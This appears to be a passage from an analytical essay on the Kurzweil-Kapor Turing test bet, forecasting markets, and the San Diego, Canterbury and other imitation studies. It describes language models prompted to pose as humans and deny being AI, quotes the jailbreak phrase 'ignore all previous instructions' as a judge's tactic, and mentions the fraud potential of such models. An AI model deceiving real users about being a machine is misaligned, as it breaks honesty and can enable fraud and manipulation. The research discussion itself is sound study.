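Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that a computer that reached human level would "necessarily soar past it", since it could read everything and share what it knew instantly. If he is right, the computer he needs in 2029 will have to hide most of what it can do. Turing had already seen that his machine would need to make mistakes in arithmetic, but a machine with expert knowledge of law, medicine and forty languages would have far more to hide. It would have to work out what an invented person wouldn't know and pretend not to know it during two hours of questioning, a skill few users would ever want their software to have.

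Honesty is a separate obstacle, because developers generally train their models to admit to being an AI when somebody sincerely asks. A developer could reasonably make an exception for the wager, since everyone involved knows it is a game, and language models do follow instructions to play a person. In experiments at San Diego, judges took some of them for humans after conversations of up to 15 minutes. Deceiving an expert for two hours is harder, and somebody would have to choose to build a model that can do it.

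Traders on Manifold's play-money market *AGI When?* have noticed the problem. One is sure that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, in which case Kapor would win under the rules as written. That seems too confident, since a developer might want the publicity. Another thinks one of the two men will most likely concede without a test. A third recalls the suggestion that it would violate the spirit of the bet for Kapor to win because the machine was too clever, but disagrees. Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a human precisely, and being clever is only part of that.

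If the machine fails in 2029, the result alone won't reveal much about its intelligence. It might have lacked the human knowledge that Kapor had in mind, or it might have answered a question too well or declined to lie. The transcripts would usually show why it failed, for example because it announced in the first minute that it was an AI or because it forgot its sister's name. But the judges only have to give verdicts and ranks, so it would help if the committee also asked for their reasons.

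The wager is a poor guide to AI's practical importance. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's predictions, points out that judges might still be able to tell an AI from a human long after AI had transformed the economy. The commenter adds that an AI that passed as human might change little, perhaps because of regulation or because it cost more than human workers.

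### The odds

Most forecasters have favoured Kurzweil, although the newest figures point the other way. On Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) covers the wager itself. In October 2025, 525 forecasters there put the chance of a pass at 85%. Play-money traders were less sure. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025, and a related market was at 52% that November, according to *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. The first of these markets pays out only if Long Now announces a result, so its price should also reflect the chance that nobody enters a suitable machine.

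The Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers any test that meets three requirements. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours of conversation. "Informed" means the judges and the human contestants are all experts on current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges try to expose the machine and the human contestants try to show that they are human. In October 2025, 175 forecasters gave a central estimate of 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

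The people in this test are harder to beat than the wager requires, but the pass mark is much lower. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least a fifth of the human contestants. In the invented results above, Judges 1 and 2 both ranked the computer above one of the three humans. The computer that failed the wager would therefore have passed this test if everyone involved had been an expert doing their best to beat it.

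The market on *AGI When?* concerns any test of similar quality. Its expected year for a pass was 2032 in December 2025, 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 in May 2026. These are averages, which a few bets on distant years can pull upwards. One trader noticed that the page had once shown 2031 while the individual bets gave a 62% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. But the scale stops at about 2050, so an average of 2046 means at most about a one-in-five chance of a pass by 2029. Models were improving throughout those months, so the change probably doesn't reflect pessimism about their abilities. Traders may have come to doubt that anyone would build a machine to pass such a test, or a few large bets may have moved the price.

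In September 2026, Kurzweil still stood by his forecast of about 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he said that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine, but he didn't mention the bet. In 2014, he expected a long period of dubious claims that a computer had passed, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). None of those claims can settle the wager, however good the experiment, because only a test held under the wager's rules counts.

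## The San Diego experiments: language models judged human after 5 and 15 minutes

The best-documented claim that a machine has passed the Turing test comes from the University of California San Diego, where the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have tested language models since 2023. Their tests last minutes rather than the hours Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on, and the judges are students and members of the public. The tests are still much better experiments than the contests Eugene Goostman entered. For their main studies, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses in advance, assigned contestants to judges at random, and published every machine's wins and losses.

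### Two-party tests and the persona prompt

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, invited the public to chat online with a single contestant for up to five minutes and then say whether it was a human or a machine. Most of the machines were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that differed mainly in their persona prompts, written instructions on what sort of person to be. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 50% of 855 games with the best prompt and 6% with the worst, though the worst was used in only 18 games. They correctly identified human contestants as human 66% of the time. They took ELIZA for a human 22% of the time, more often than GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, with any prompt.

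The winning prompt described someone young and sassy who had heard about the game on TikTok, typed fast in lower case and was "pretty bad at math". Telling a model to make more spelling mistakes generally helped it pass as human. This persona hid how much GPT-4 knew, unlike Eugene's, which excused gaps in the program's knowledge.

For a follow-up study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 paid participants through the website Prolific. Judges identified GPT-4 as human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and humans in 67%. They concluded that GPT-4 passed this version of the test, because 54% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

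That conclusion is doubtful, because 50% doesn't mean much in a two-party test. A judge who calls everybody human gives every machine a score of 100%, and one who calls everybody a machine gives every machine zero, but neither can tell machines from people. It is better to compare a machine's score with that of real people, and GPT-4 scored 13 points lower, a statistically significant gap. If half the contestants had been human and half GPT-4, these judges would have been right about 57% of the time. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in the published version under the same title, added a second group of judges, all undergraduates. The result was much stronger with the newer GPT-4o, which used the same prompt and convinced 77% of them that it was human, compared with 71% for real people.

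The same problem affects the largest experiment of this kind, an online game with more than 1.5 million players. According to *Who are you?* (2026), players chatted for two minutes and identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but only 60% of games against a bot. Part of that difference may be because players were generally inclined to answer "human".

### The three-party studies

A three-party test removes this problem, because the judge knows that one contestant is human and has to say which. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports three such studies. The first two had a five-minute limit, one with 126 psychology undergraduates at San Diego and the other with 158 people from Prolific, who were about eighteen years older on average.

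Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human contestant. The judge saw both conversations side by side and could send each contestant one message of up to 300 characters at a time. Unlike the human contestants in Eugene's 2014 test, these contestants tried to convince the judge that they were human. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge.

The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each tested with two prompts. The short prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. It also included recent news, the instructions given to the human contestants, and local facts such as the psychology department's class schedule. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after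 trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

They also included GPT-4o with the short prompt, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as a check on the judges. If the judges couldn't tell ELIZA from a human, a 50% win rate for GPT-4.5 might mean only that they weren't paying attention.

These are the win rates from the 1,023 games. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published wins and losses and show which true rates are reasonably compatible with the results.

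| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 67–78% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 50–62% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 15–30% |

Judges identified GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human, instead of the real person, in almost three games out of four. In earlier three-party tests, including the one at Canterbury, judges detected older language models more than 90% of the time.

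### Applying the pass marks

Under the 70% mark, a machine needs a win rate of only 30%. GPT-4.5 passes easily with its persona. Without personas, GPT-4.5 still passes at 36%, and LLaMa passes at 38%. The students were harder to fool than the Prolific judges, and if they had been the only judges, both models would have failed without their personas. ELIZA falls a little short. Among the Prolific judges, it won 20 of its 73 games, and two more wins would have put it above 30%, so the mark isn't much use for identifying intelligent machines.

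With a pass mark of 50%, only the two models with personas pass, and LLaMa does so only because of the Prolific judges. The San Diego experiments didn't include the man-woman game, so we can't make Turing's own comparison for these judges. At Canterbury, the men in that game fooled their judges in 57% of trials. If men in San Diego had fooled judges equally often, GPT-4.5 would still pass and LLaMa would narrowly fail.

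Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, provided that ELIZA's win rate is significantly below 50%. By this rule, LLaMa with a persona passed among the students, winning 49 of 108 games, or 45%. That result is consistent with the judges guessing but doesn't show that they were. The 95% interval for those games runs from 36% to 55%, so LLaMa's true win rate might be 50%, or it might be 38%, in which case the judges would be picking out the human more than six times in ten.

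The rule also makes it easier for a machine to pass in a small experiment. A machine that wins 3 games out of 10 is not significantly below 50%, but one that wins 30 out of 100 clearly is. The ELIZA check only rules out experiments too weak to catch ELIZA, so an experiment can pass the check and still be too weak to catch a slightly better machine. With Prolific judges, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games, or 42%, which was also not significantly below chance. Jones and Bergen don't treat this as a robust pass, since the same model failed clearly with the students.

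To support a claim of equality, the researchers would have to choose a margin beforehand, say five points either side of 50%, and show that the whole confidence interval fell inside it. An interval that narrow requires nearly 400 games, and no machine in the five-minute studies played more than 254.

The result for GPT-4.5 with its persona doesn't depend on any of this, because its interval starts at 67%. But that interval also excludes 50%, so the judges weren't simply guessing. Jones and Bergen accept that, in one sense, the model therefore failed to be indistinguishable from a person. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed, one might well win most of the time because of personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human.

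### Fifteen minutes

The third study tripled the time limit to 15 minutes, and judges couldn't stop early. Another 205 people from Prolific played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages in each conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt.

| Machine | Wins | Games | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 89 | 150 | 59% | 51–67% |
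| LLaMa with persona | 84 | 151 | 56% | 48–63% |
| ELIZA | 16 | 95 | 17% | 11–26% |

Both language models again pass by the 50% mark, so it is hard to attribute the earlier results to time pressure alone. But the extra time may have helped the judges. Among Prolific judges, LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games and ELIZA 27%, and both did about ten points worse in the longer test. Neither drop is large enough to rule out chance. GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4.5 had, but the two models differed as well as the time limits.

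Other evidence on timing is mixed. In the five-minute studies, judges were right about LLaMa more often in longer games, but in the fifteen-minute study, the number of messages made no difference. The wager's interviews last eight times as long as the fifteen-minute games, with a single contestant at a time, so we can't predict their results from these figures. Jones and Bergen suggest trying tests of an hour or more, along with expert judges and rewards for accuracy.

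### What the judges asked

In 61% of the five-minute games, judges made small talk about the contestant's day, job or other personal details. In half of the games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing illustrated with a chess problem and a sum. Judges mostly explained their verdicts by citing the contestant's writing style or the flow of the conversation, and some said they could "just tell".

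Judges rarely used the most effective approaches, which were typing something bizarre, such as random letters, and trying a "jailbreak", a stock phrase like "ignore all previous instructions" that can make a language model drop its role. Weintraub had recommended gibberish for exposing his own program in 1991. Jones and Bergen warn that the tactics may not explain the judges' success, since the people who thought of them may have been better judges.

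Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, although Kapor had expected a machine without a body to give itself away on such matters. Jones and Bergen point out that models have read a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. But Kapor had in mind a clever judge with two hours to follow up on vague answers, which a judge with four messages can't do much. In the 2024 study, however, judges who asked about human experiences had been right 75% of the time, so the value of a question seems to change with the machine and the format.

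The students had more in common with their human contestants than the Prolific judges did, so they could ask about slang or where to eat on campus. They also asked more logic and maths questions. They were more accurate with almost every type of question, but most of them still judged GPT-4.5 to be the human rather than a fellow student. Knowing about language models or using chatbots often made no consistent difference to judges' accuracy in any of the three studies.

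Judges tended to be right when they picked a contestant as the human for not knowing something "that any AI should know", which was one of the more reliable reasons for a choice.

### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a contestant fits the judge's idea of a human, or how much the contestant differs from the judge's idea of a machine. Real people don't always fit the judge's idea of a human. Cynthia Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare, for example, counted against her. A machine that fits that idea better can therefore beat a real person, even if the idea is wrong.

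ELIZA's results fit this explanation. Some judges chose it as the human because it was sarcastic or because, as one put it, "I don't think AI would be so rude." They were comparing it with the polite, helpful chatbots they knew. GPT-4o, which is one of those chatbots, won about as often as ELIZA despite being far more capable, so the win rate is not a sensible measure of intelligence.

The persona prompt is even better evidence because it lets us compare a model with itself. Adding a few paragraphs about an introverted teenager raises GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without giving it any facts that matter or improving its reasoning. Most of the difference between failing and passing therefore has little to do with intelligence as people normally understand the word.

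Jones and Bergen deny that the prompt disqualifies the result. They argue that every machine needs some instructions, ELIZA included, and that a language model with none would fail trivially by saying it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into the model, making the prompt unnecessary. These are good answers to the charge of cheating, but they don't explain the doubling. Bergen comes closer in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he says that the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take". On that view, the short prompt also tests whether a model can work out what will look human to a stranger, while the persona prompt provides that information.

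The researchers also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the results, because a machine judged human 50% of the time has to seem more human than the actual person in half its games. This seems right, although the studies lack a control in the form of an ELIZA that uses slang and makes typing errors. Such a program would presumably still fail to follow the conversation by the second message. Following a conversation and giving relevant answers takes real competence with language, which all the language models had with or without a persona. Beyond that, the judges mostly looked for charm and a believable manner.

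Jones and Bergen chose GPT-4.5's persona because it had done well in earlier games, but the human contestants got no comparable help. Jones and Bergen wonder whether humans would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old, which would be easy to test. If coaching raised the human score by twenty points, that would suggest GPT-4.5 seemed "more human than humans" because it was better rehearsed.

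### Newer models and other judges

Models stronger than those in these studies have since appeared. They may not be judged human more often, since a more capable machine has more ability to conceal, but newer experiments suggest that judges still have trouble telling them from people. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected judges to do better than chance, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and spoken Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

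The model wrote its own persona. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a suitable prompt, and it produced a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes in incomplete sentences, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. This partly answers Bergen's doubt, as a newer model did identify what would look human, though only after someone asked it to. The researchers added one instruction, to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a possible clue.

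Judges cited spoken-style Finnish as the mark of a human in 23 rounds and were right in only two. Judges who looked for technical signs of a language model did better. Everyone was judging and answering at the same time, and judges asked only about five questions each, so the games fell short of the long test Kurzweil wanted, even though they took between 30 and 100 minutes. With so few games, the model's true win rate could be anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds. An earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, gives Kapor some support. The model could use climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

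Larger and more unusual formats give less clear-cut results. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions where everyone was both judge and contestant. People sometimes mistook models for humans. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including conversation and image captioning, in more than 72,000 tests.

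These win rates don't show why a judge fails. The machine's writing may be the same as a person's, or there may be differences that the judge doesn't notice. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate the two possibilities. They had people and GPT models write answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. More than 3,800 people each saw one human answer beside one machine answer and had to say which was which. There was no live chat, and the models were not told to sound human.

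People identified GPT-5 less accurately than GPT-4, though still slightly better than chance. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors could distinguish GPT-5's answers from human ones about 92% of the time. People made poor use of these differences, and many still treated a long answer as a sign of a machine, which had worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5.

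GPT-5 was a far better judge than the people were, which is a recent change. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4 was worse than people at the same task, and in one version it chose wrongly more often than right. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave transcripts from a two-party Turing test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a fresh set of people, and these judges rated GPT-4 more human than the real people in the transcripts. Short written answers are easier to analyse than a conversation with a persona, so GPT-5's success may not carry over to the San Diego games. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has turned 557 pairs of those conversations into a standard test for machine judges, which should make it possible to find out.

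## The Canterbury experiment: an untimed test with the opposite result

At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, judges with no time limit correctly identified a language model in 36 of 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues first posted their study in 2025. When they revised it in August 2026, they discussed the San Diego results and still concluded that claims of a machine passing the Turing test are premature. Both teams used the three-party test with mostly non-expert judges.

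### Two rooms and no clock

The researchers wanted to follow Turing's 1950 instructions more closely than anyone had before. They ran 37 games between a machine and a human and, as a benchmark, 37 of Turing's party games between a man and a woman. Each of the 185 participants played only once. Following Turing's rule against expert jurors, the researchers kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the machine games, and people with psychology expertise out of the man-woman games.

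The judge sat in one room, with a separate laptop for each contestant, and the contestants sat in another. The judge had to wait for a contestant's reply before sending that contestant another message. Everyone practised on a dummy chatbot first. The experimenter waited outside and watched over Zoom. To finish, the judge put a sticky note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and one reading "HUMAN" on the other, then moved a chess piece into the camera's view. Experimenters have much less control online, since a judge at home may be answering the phone or watching television.

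The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers chose it after asking several chatbots whether they were bots and whether they were men or women, rejecting any that admitted to being bots or avoided stating a gender. Its prompt told it to pose as a Canterbury student with a gender-neutral name. It had to answer in formal language with frequent grammatical mistakes, using no more than two sentences. If asked whether it was a robot, it had to deny it in a single sentence.

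Judges identified the machine in 97% of its games and the man in 43% of his. The machine therefore won only 3% of its games and failed by all three pass marks, while the men fooled their judges 57% of the time. One sentence in the paper assigns these scores to the wrong games, but the abstract and the statistical tables confirm the figures given here.

The median machine game lasted about 12 minutes and the median man-woman game about 24. Only four machine games ended within five minutes, and the judge was right in all four. Across both kinds of game, length did not predict whether the judge would be right, but this is weak evidence about the machine games because judges made only one mistake in them. The judges also decided when to stop, and a judge who spots the machine early has no reason to carry on. We therefore can't infer how accurate the judges would have been if the researchers had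 cut the games short.

### Why Canterbury and San Diego disagree

Chance can't explain the Canterbury result, even with so few games. If the judges had been guessing, their chance of getting at least 36 out of 37 right would have been about one in 3.6 billion. The man-woman benchmark is much less precise, but the top of its plausible range is 59%, far below the 97% at Canterbury.

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that time limits explain the earlier passes. A judge with five minutes to divide between two contestants may settle for simple questions, and a machine can use up the time with long replies. They also point out that judges in San Diego's fifteen-minute study came closer to 50% than they had in five minutes, which raises the question of what would happen with no limit.

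More time may help judges, but other results make this explanation less convincing. About half of the Canterbury judges had finished within 12 minutes, which is less time than the San Diego judges had when GPT-5 won 59% of its games. In a test by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría, which Temtsin and colleagues describe, judges had only seven minutes and identified an older model, ChatGPT-4, in nine games out of ten. Games in the Finnish test ran much longer, but judges did no better than chance against the newer ChatGPT 5.2, although they asked few questions.

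The model and its prompt probably matter more. In San Diego, GPT-4o won only 21% of its games without a persona, and a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The Canterbury experiment used an older model and a prompt asking for formal language, whereas the San Diego persona used slang. Formal sentences full of deliberate mistakes may not sound much like a student. The prompt also told the model to pause before answering, as if it were thinking and typing. A language model can't delay its own replies, so the chat software has to add the pause, and the paper doesn't mention that it did. If the replies came without a delay, a judge could have identified the machine from its speed alone.

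Local knowledge may have helped too. The judge and the human contestant both came from the university and could talk about its buildings, courses and cafés. The prompt described GPT-4-Turbo as a student there but contained no facts about the university. The San Diego prompts included local facts, but the students there were still harder to fool than the Prolific judges.

A comparison with ELIZA suggests that the setting made a difference. In San Diego, ELIZA won 17% of its fifteen-minute games and a larger share of its five-minute games. If GPT-4-Turbo had been as convincing at Canterbury as ELIZA was in the fifteen-minute games, it would have had less than a 1% chance of winning at most one of 37 games. Either the prompt made a modern language model less convincing than a program from the 1960s, which is possible, or the Canterbury judges were better at the task. They had come in person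 to play a single game, and may have tried harder than people playing several rounds online. ELIZA wasn't tested at Canterbury, so we can't check which explanation is right.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using judges from one campus and varying three things independently: an older or a newer model, the formal prompt or the slangy persona, and five minutes or unlimited time. About 350 games, or 44 for each of the eight combinations, would probably be enough to detect a 15-point effect of the model, the prompt or the time limit, because each comparison would use all the games. LLaMa-3.1-405B would be a sensible choice for the newer model, since it was tested in San Diego and its weights are public. Adding games with ELIZA would show how good the judges were, and adding judges from another city would show how much local knowledge helped.

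A simpler first step would be to repeat the Canterbury experiment with LLaMa and its San Diego persona, changing nothing else. If judges still identified it as the machine almost every time, the setting would be the likely explanation. If they mistook it for the human in about half its games, that would point to GPT-4-Turbo and its prompt.

The Canterbury experiment gives good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo failed with this prompt, but little evidence about current models. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to other language models because progress has become "incremental". That is hard to accept, since GPT-4-Turbo was already several generations old when they revised the paper, and the San Diego results show large differences between models and between prompts.

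### Judges who could only read

Zhang and colleagues got similarly conflicting results within a single project, published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. They collected 72,191 judgements on six tasks. In most tasks, the judge saw one answer and had to say whether it came from a person or a machine, but could not ask questions.

The 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* describes the tasks. People and machines wrote captions for photographs, said which word came to mind after a cue word, and chatted about set topics. They also named the main colour in a picture and three things they saw in it. For the last task, an eye tracker recorded people's eye movements as they looked at a picture, and programs generated artificial ones. The researchers then compared human judges with simple AI judges, which were programs trained on answers labelled "human" or "machine".

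| Task | People right about human answers | People right about machine answers | AI judges compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | Better (72% and 83%) |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | Much better |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | Similar on humans, better on machines (65% and 67%) |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | Worse |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | Much better (90% and 72%) |
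| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | Much better (79% and 80%) |

Half of the answers came from people, so averaging the two percentages for human judges gives their overall accuracy, which was between 53% and 58% on every task, not far above guessing. These figures combine results for good and bad imitators. The researchers also tried GPT-4o on all six tasks without training it for any of them, and human judges' accuracy against it was between 44% and 56%.

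Some of these near-passes reflect the judges' limitations more than the machines' abilities. When the researchers laid recorded eye movements over the wrong pictures, judges scored only 50% at telling human from machine. They evidently knew little about what normal eye movements look like, so a machine didn't need to be very good to fool them. In the colour task, a simple formula based on average colour passed as human 34% of the time.

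The machines did much worse when judges could question them. In a live three-party test on a phone app, judges asked a person and GPT-3.5 between one and twenty questions and identified the machine every time. When judges only read transcripts, ChatGPT-3.5 had been a better imitator than most of the other models. Judges in the live test could ask about personal matters or technical subjects that few people know. The model sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI, and the length and timing of its replies may also have given it away. The judges made no mistakes even when the human contestants tried to imitate a machine.

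The researchers then repeated the live test with a newer model, Llama 3, and switched off its safeguards. Judges now made mistakes in conversations of up to eight exchanges, though they did better as the conversations got longer. This gives some support to the Canterbury team's view of time limits. It also shows how much changing the model and settings can alter the result, even with the same app and kind of game.

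The AI judges often detected differences that people missed. The caption judge was not given the photographs, and the conversation judge was given only one sentence at a time. In conversation, the older chatbot BlenderBot was the hardest machine for people to detect and the easiest for the AI judge. People probably paid attention to whether the conversation made sense, while the AI judge detected patterns in the wording.

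The comparison was uneven because the AI judges had learnt from thousands of labelled examples. The researchers retrained them on only as many examples as they gave people in a separate experiment with feedback. People did better on captions, the two were about equal on conversation, and the AI judges still did better on word associations. The 33 AI experts were better than other human judges at recognising machine answers, but not at recognising human ones.

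Zhang and colleagues don't treat their tests as a measure of intelligence. More accurate captioning programs didn't reliably seem more human. A caption can describe a picture correctly but leave out what a person would find striking about it.

### Should researchers retire the test?

In October 2025, a meeting at the Royal Society in London marked the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. The speakers broadly agreed that the test was outdated, Paul Marks reports in *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". The philosopher Peter Millican thought ELIZA had already undermined the test by showing how easy deception was. Marcus accepted that language models arguably pass, but called them "deeply flawed imitators" and complained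 that their success encourages society to make enormous bets on AGI being close.

Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, objected instead that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. She also doubted that Turing expected anyone to take his paper so seriously. His student Robin Gandy recalled that Turing wrote it quickly and with relish, and saw it as propaganda for the young field of computing.

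Temtsin and colleagues cite Marks's article and a 2025 Nature report by Elizabeth Gibney, headlined "AI language models killed the Turing test", as calls to abandon the test. They reply that nobody can legitimately dismiss it before running it as Turing intended. Their result is a fair answer to Hall, because their judges were not experts and the machine fooled only one of them. But it doesn't answer Dillon, who can still ask what passing the test proves, however hard it is to pass.

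François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, also wanted a different kind of test. In *Beyond Turing*, a Communications of the ACM article written nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, he said that a good test needs an exact goal and a measure of how close a system is to it, whereas the Turing test is about deceiving people. He preferred his own test, ARC, a game "you cannot practice for" in which the contestant works out an unfamiliar rule from three examples. At the time, the best AI systems solved about 30% of its puzzles and people about 80%. Chollet had said that language models had "no ability to adapt", but AI systems have since done far better on puzzles of this kind. Either language models can now adapt, or his test can be beaten without adapting.

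The same article describes a proposal by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and the computer scientist Marco Ragni. They would ask a machine whether "Ann is intelligent" implies that Ann is intelligent or rich or both. Logically it does, but most people say it doesn't, because nothing suggests that Ann might be rich. The researchers would ask the machine to explain its answer, then look in its code for parts that reason as people do. Shah, who had helped to run the Loebner contests, replied that a judge in a Turing test can already ask for explanations. She is right, but a judge can't inspect the code. It is also unclear why an intelligent machine should have to depart from logic as most people do.

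The Canterbury team has another reason for keeping the test, even if it doesn't measure intelligence. They say there is no established method for measuring how well a chatbot can deceive people. A machine that passes as human might be useful for fraud or political manipulation, so a pass could serve as a warning. Zhang and colleagues also think it is important to know whether machines can pass as people, regardless of whether passing shows intelligence. For this purpose, a persona prompt isn't a flaw in the experiment, because a fraudster would write one too. Ordinary people would also be better judges than experts, since they are the likely victims. Anyone who shares Marcus's worry that people trust chatbots too much has a reason to want this kind of test.

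A 2026 article in Science objects to measuring AI against people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge University AI centre, says that researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but that its focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussions of AGI. If so, retiring the test won't change much while people still ask when a machine will match or replace a human.

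### Is a pass evidence of human-level intelligence?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that it does. None of them is one of the San Diego experimenters, though Leon Bergen shares a surname with one, Benjamin Bergen.

In her summary of the argument for UC San Diego, Erika Johnson says they take general intelligence to mean ability across many domains, with real depth in each. It doesn't have to be perfect, cover every task or work as a human mind does. They divide the evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly anyone makes. They think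 the best language models have reached the first two levels, and they consider this enough for general intelligence.

They don't treat the Turing test as a criterion. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as writing, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." Their argument hardly depends on the San Diego result, because the judges there mostly made small talk, and solving hard problems in several fields is much better evidence of intellectual ability. The Canterbury result wouldn't weaken their case much either, since a machine can be intelligent and still easy to recognise as a machine.

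Some critics think Chen and colleagues change their definition partway through their argument. In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story notes that they first describe AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias". Their definition uses humans as the standard, so if controlling a body involves cognitive tasks, they need a reason to leave those out. *Turing cycles*, a blog post from February 2026, makes a similar criticism, that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Chen and colleagues can answer that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world mainly through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. His case shows that a person can lose most movement and remain intelligent, but not that someone could acquire a human range of abilities without ever having moved.

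In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even in pictures they have never seen, but nobody concludes that they reason as we do. The paper also cites a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

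The news study is a good reason not to infer too much from matching verdicts. But the difference it found was in behaviour, so a judge in a Turing test could look for it by giving both contestants a doubtful story and asking how sure they were. The three critics also played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, saying that the solutions mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. That part of their case is now out of date, because AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

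*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but we know that engineers built language models to predict text. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do without assuming they understand anything, so establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

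No machine could meet this demand, since a complete account of its mechanism would explain its behaviour. A complete account of a person's brain would presumably explain their behaviour too, and we wouldn't then conclude that people had never been intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't tell us how it does so. The Othello network predicted moves by keeping track of the board, which its builders discovered only by looking inside it.

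The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the same Daily Nous discussion, makes a more careful case for treating people and machines differently. He argues that because a lookup table could give all the right answers without any intelligence, behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, and its strength depends on what else we know. A quick look at an apple in a grocery store is enough to tell you that it grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like apples. Maudlin likewise thinks that knowing a speaker is a human being with a normal brain supports the inference from good answers to intelligence, while knowing that engineers built the speaker to produce such answers weakens it.

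Maudlin is right that this isn't simple prejudice. His apple example explains why the same conversation can be better evidence about a stranger than about a machine. But a shopper who doubts an apple can cut it open, and it is less clear what to look for inside a language model. Maudlin goes further and says that language models *prove* an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. The apple example supports asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person, but it doesn't establish how much more would be enough.

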